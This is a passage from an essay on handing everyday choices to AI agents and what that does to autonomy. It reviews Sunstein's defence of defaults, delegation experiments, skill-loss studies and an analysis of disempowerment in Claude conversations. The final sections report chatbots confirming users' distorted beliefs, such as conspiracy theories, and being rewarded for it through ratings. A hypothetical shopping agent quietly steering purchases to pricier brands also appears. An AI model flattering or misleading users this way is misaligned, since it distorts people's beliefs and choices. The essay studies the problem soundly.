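Step 3 is most worrying when small choices add up. If systems pick most of what Lena reads, watches and eats for ten years, they will have done much to shape who she is, even though she may never have seen a single choice as worth fighting over. Still, the number of delegated choices is a poor measure of the loss. Someone who delegates 200 purchases a month but chooses their own job, friends and politics governs more of their life than someone who makes their own purchases but delegates those larger choices.

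Premise 4 is a factual claim about what happens to skills, and researchers have begun to test it.

### Choosing not to choose

The best-known reply comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that deciding not to decide is also a choice. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) argues that institutions may be acting paternalistically when they make people choose against their wishes. *Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's book on the subject in the New Rambler Review, gives satellite navigation as a case where people want to hand over decisions. Making a driver pick every street would go against what she wanted. The review also cites Sunstein's point that nobody could actively choose everything.

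In *Autonomy by Default*, Sunstein goes further, arguing that defaults can increase autonomy by leaving people free to concentrate on their most pressing concerns. Having to choose uses up limited attention, which Sunstein calls a "bandwidth tax" and regards as itself an intrusion on autonomy. The evidence on decision fatigue supports only part of this, since choosing takes time but probably doesn't make later choices much worse.

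For Sunstein, whether people should choose for themselves depends largely on the costs of decisions and the costs of errors. Suppose Ana would need an hour, which she values at €15, to choose a present for her mother. She has a 10% chance of picking something her mother dislikes, a mistake she would pay €40 to avoid. The expected cost of choosing for herself is then €15 + 10% × €40 = €19. With an agent that takes none of her time and makes half as many mistakes, the expected cost is 5% × €40 = €2.

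By this count Ana should delegate and save €17. But she may reasonably refuse, because the present means more to both of them if she chose it. If having chosen it herself is worth more than €17 to her, she does better by choosing, even though the agent is faster and more accurate. Having chosen the washing powder herself is worth nothing to her, so she can decide whether to delegate that by comparing the two costs alone.

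Philosophers disagree about whether someone who freely gives up control remains autonomous. Some hold that people who live under another person's command are not autonomous, even if they accepted it voluntarily. Critics reply that this definition reserves autonomy for ways of life its supporters approve of. It would exclude a nun who knowingly takes a vow of obedience, although she may be living exactly as she thinks she should.

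Sunstein's reply establishes that Ana can hand over a choice autonomously, but not that she still governs that part of her life a year later. By then she may have forgotten what the system does for her, or be unable to tell that it is doing the job badly.

### Groceries, news and friends

The reply works well for a standing grocery order. Ana set it up, she knows roughly what it covers, and she can cancel it before next Thursday. She also eats the food, so she can tell whether it is good.

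The danger is that Ana will stop checking what the agent buys. According to The New Rambler Review, people will reject a default if it is bad enough. But if the agent gradually moved her to more expensive brands, adding 1% a month to her bill, she would be paying nearly 13% more after a year, and no single order would look wrong. She could catch this by occasionally comparing the agent's basket with one she had picked herself.

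The reply hardly applies to a news feed that someone never knowingly chose. Lena installed an app to see what her friends were doing, and it came with a ranked feed. If she didn't know there was a choice about the ranking, she can't have decided to leave it to the app.

Sunstein also defends defaults more broadly, whether or not people chose them. *Autonomy by Default* argues that including people in voter registration and school meals unless they opt out compromises nobody's autonomy. On this view, a default does compromise autonomy if it takes away people's rights or interests without their explicit consent.

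A default feed is harder to defend than a school meal. Most families would want the meal, whereas the feed also serves a company's interest in engagement and uses people's attention and data. Few people read terms of service, so Lena's acceptance of them does little to justify the feed. She can delete the app, but Meta didn't reliably keep users' choice of feed until a Dutch court ordered it to. Asking every user once which feed they want would take perhaps half a minute of their attention.

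An agent that picks Ana's friends is different again, because she could sign up for it knowingly. Parents, colleagues and friends have also always influenced whom people meet. If the agent only makes introductions, Ana still decides whom to see again, and that choice makes a friendship hers more than the introduction does.

But if the agent cuts 200 people to five, she can't judge the 195 it rejected. Her new friends will also influence her values, so her later approval of them will partly result from the agent's choice. If such agents lean towards popular choices, her circle may also become less distinctive. And if the agent writes her messages, the people she meets will base their impressions of her on the agent's words.

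Sunstein's reply therefore depends on three conditions, which these cases meet to different degrees:

| Condition | Grocery order | News feed | Agent that picks friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what was handed over | Yes | Often not | Yes, though perhaps not how it chooses |
| Being able to take it back | Yes, within a week | Only if the setting is easy to find and stays as the user left it | She can quit, but she can't get back the years |
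| Being able to judge the result | Mostly | Barely, because the rejected posts are invisible | Partly, and her friends influence her judgement |

Ana has to know whose goals the system serves to understand what she has handed over. If the agent that picks her groceries earns a commission on them, she needs to know about the commission.

Taking back a choice delegated to an agent can require more than a cancel button. If the agent holds the only record of a household's allergies, clothes sizes and past orders, a user who leaves will spend an evening rebuilding that record. If she has also forgotten how to plan a week's meals, she will need more time to relearn it.

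Of these conditions, delegation is most likely to undermine Ana's ability to judge the result, because people learn to judge things partly by choosing them. She could keep in practice by doing one order in ten herself.

### What people won't hand over

People sometimes make a decision themselves even when doing so costs them money. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one about hiring and one about forecasting, in which participants with money at stake could delegate decisions to an AI agent or to another person. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew the delegate performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, so distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people generally prefer to make decisions themselves.

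This is good evidence because it comes from what people did with real incentives. However, it measures a wish to keep authority, which participants may have had because, for example, they enjoyed the task or thought they were better than the average person the delegate had beaten. Keeping authority is also different from self-government. A manager who insists on doing all the hiring and does it badly keeps control but doesn't get the good staff they care about.

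People sometimes give up decisions willingly. *Trust in Interactions with AI Systems*, a research summary from the Swiss economics institute TWI, describes an experiment with lotteries in which most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the average payout. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that used their past choices to try to pick what they would have picked themselves. They were also more likely to abandon the second algorithm after it won them nothing.

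This result gives some reason to doubt that people will welcome agents built around their preferences. The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as the main explanation. Perhaps people understood exactly what they were handing over to an algorithm that maximised payouts, but not to one that relied on "modern decision science".

How much control people want also depends on what the decision is about. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments with 841 people, who compared algorithms with human decision-makers in financial and romantic situations. The options differed in how much control they left people and how much benefit they offered. Participants showed little automatic dislike of algorithms. They traded control against benefits, and how they weighed the two depended on the situation. People may even prefer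 a machine for a moral decision. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, which found more demand for delegating such a decision to an AI than to a human.

Surveys cover more of everyday life, but the delegation is hypothetical. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) listed 45 tasks an agent might do, across nine areas of life. Each of the 289 participants, all American adults who had used AI, considered one task from each area. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than tasks involving health, mental health or work. People who worried that automating a task would make their life less fulfilling wanted less automation.

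Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final say. Their analysis of the written answers gives stronger evidence that people want to be involved than that they want the final say. About 66% of answers asked the AI to help or suggest, 48% asked it to carry out the task, and fewer than 9% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide. Answers could fall into more than one category. Some people may not have mentioned the final say because they took it for granted.

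### Feeling in control

Explaining a recommendation can make people feel less in charge, even though the explanation should help them decide whether to accept it. In an experiment in *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made decisions for an organisation with recommendations from an AI. Students given detailed reasons for the recommendations rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, compared with 3.84 for those given minimal reasons.

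At 0.19 standard deviations, the effect is small, and it concerns only how students said they felt.

The lower rating might have been more accurate, if the reasons made students notice how much of the thinking the AI had done. But a detailed argument may also be harder to reject, in which case students really did have less control. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

The drop was about twice as large for men as for women (0.137 against 0.063) and disappeared among 23- to 25-year-olds. Students who were especially open to new experiences felt more autonomous when given detailed reasons. The paper suggests that systems could adapt their explanations to users' personalities, but this seems premature. If about half the students were men, the gap between the sexes could easily be due to chance.

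Who starts the delegation also matters. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes research by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control, and are more satisfied, when they hand over a task themselves. When the software takes the initiative, they may resist it. The feeling of control has a reasonable basis here, because someone who started the delegation at least knows that it happened. But a company could produce the same feeling by adding a "choose for me" button to a choice that its system would have made anyway.

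### Lost practice and growing dependence

Other studies measure autonomy as a skill by letting people use AI and then testing what they can do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people did better with AI, but that after only 10 to 15 minutes of use, their performance dropped sharply when it was taken away. They also gave up more readily, particularly if they had used the AI to get direct answers.

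In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in a three-part experiment. Making AI help cheaper led them to ask for more of it, and those who asked did worse after it was gone. But people who are bad at puzzles probably ask for more help, which weakens the evidence that the help itself did harm. The paper's model linked improvement more closely to how much people kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they asked for help. If the same is true of shopping, Ana would lose less if she formed her own view before consulting an agent.

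None of this research tested whether people get worse at choosing what they like, since a logic puzzle, unlike a choice of film, has a right answer. Judging the news is a little closer to that kind of choice. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with an AI helped people judge news while they had access to it, but they didn't learn its methods. Without it, they became worse at detecting fake stories, though they recognized real ones as well as before. People who rely on an assistant to check the news may therefore lose the ability to notice its mistakes.

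The same paper cites a finding that doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without AI. That is alarming for medicine, but choosing pasta sauce is different because it doesn't take the years of training that doctors need to read such images.

People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. By this standard, Marek's sense of direction probably doesn't matter much, but a reader's ability to recognise a fake story does.

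At least two studies have followed people for months. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about lost skills and addiction, describes a four-month study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people wrote essays with generative AI, with a search engine or with neither. Those who used generative AI consistently did worse on neural, linguistic and behavioural measures.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for over a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the average was still only about an eighth of the way up the scale. Their positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened over the same period.

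Using something more while caring about it less could be a sign of compulsion, but it also happens when people get used to a useful tool, such as a washing machine. AI tools also improved during that year, so people may have relied on them more because the tools could do more.

The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) attributed their dependence to constant use, the appeal of efficiency and the habit of delegating. They felt that their abilities had weakened and that they had lost confidence. These are self-reports too, and people can lose confidence in an ability they still have. Even so, someone who no longer trusts their own judgement is unlikely to go back to making choices they have delegated.

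### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring self-government itself. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, since a patient who follows a doctor's advice may be doing exactly what she thinks best.

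The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. AI models rated each relevant conversation for its potential to disempower the user. They also looked for signs that the user had actually been disempowered, such as expressions of regret.

| What the models detected | Share of conversations | Roughly |
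|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that users had acted against their values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

Rates were much higher for personal matters. The models classified about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential, and about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An agent that picked Ana's friends would be making choices about relationships and lifestyle, the area with the highest rate.

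Some users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a partner, an ex or a relative, then regretted sending them. They said things like "it wasn't me" and wished they had listened to their own intuition. They knew what they had delegated and could judge the result, but they couldn't take back a message that someone had already read.

The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates are also rough estimates. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that a person called mild could count as moderate. The researchers looked at each conversation separately and didn't follow users over time. Someone who regretted a message the next morning and never told Claude would not be counted, so the figures may understate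 how common actual disempowerment is.

Disempowering potential also seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As models improved, they may also have left less feedback about ordinary mistakes, which would make worrying conversations a larger share of the sample.

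Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted against their values, as one would expect from people who regretted what they had done. Ratings were higher than average when users had adopted distorted beliefs, perhaps because they were grateful to the chatbot for confirming a belief, such as a conspiracy theory.

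A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings may therefore reward it for misleading people. The researchers also tested a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.
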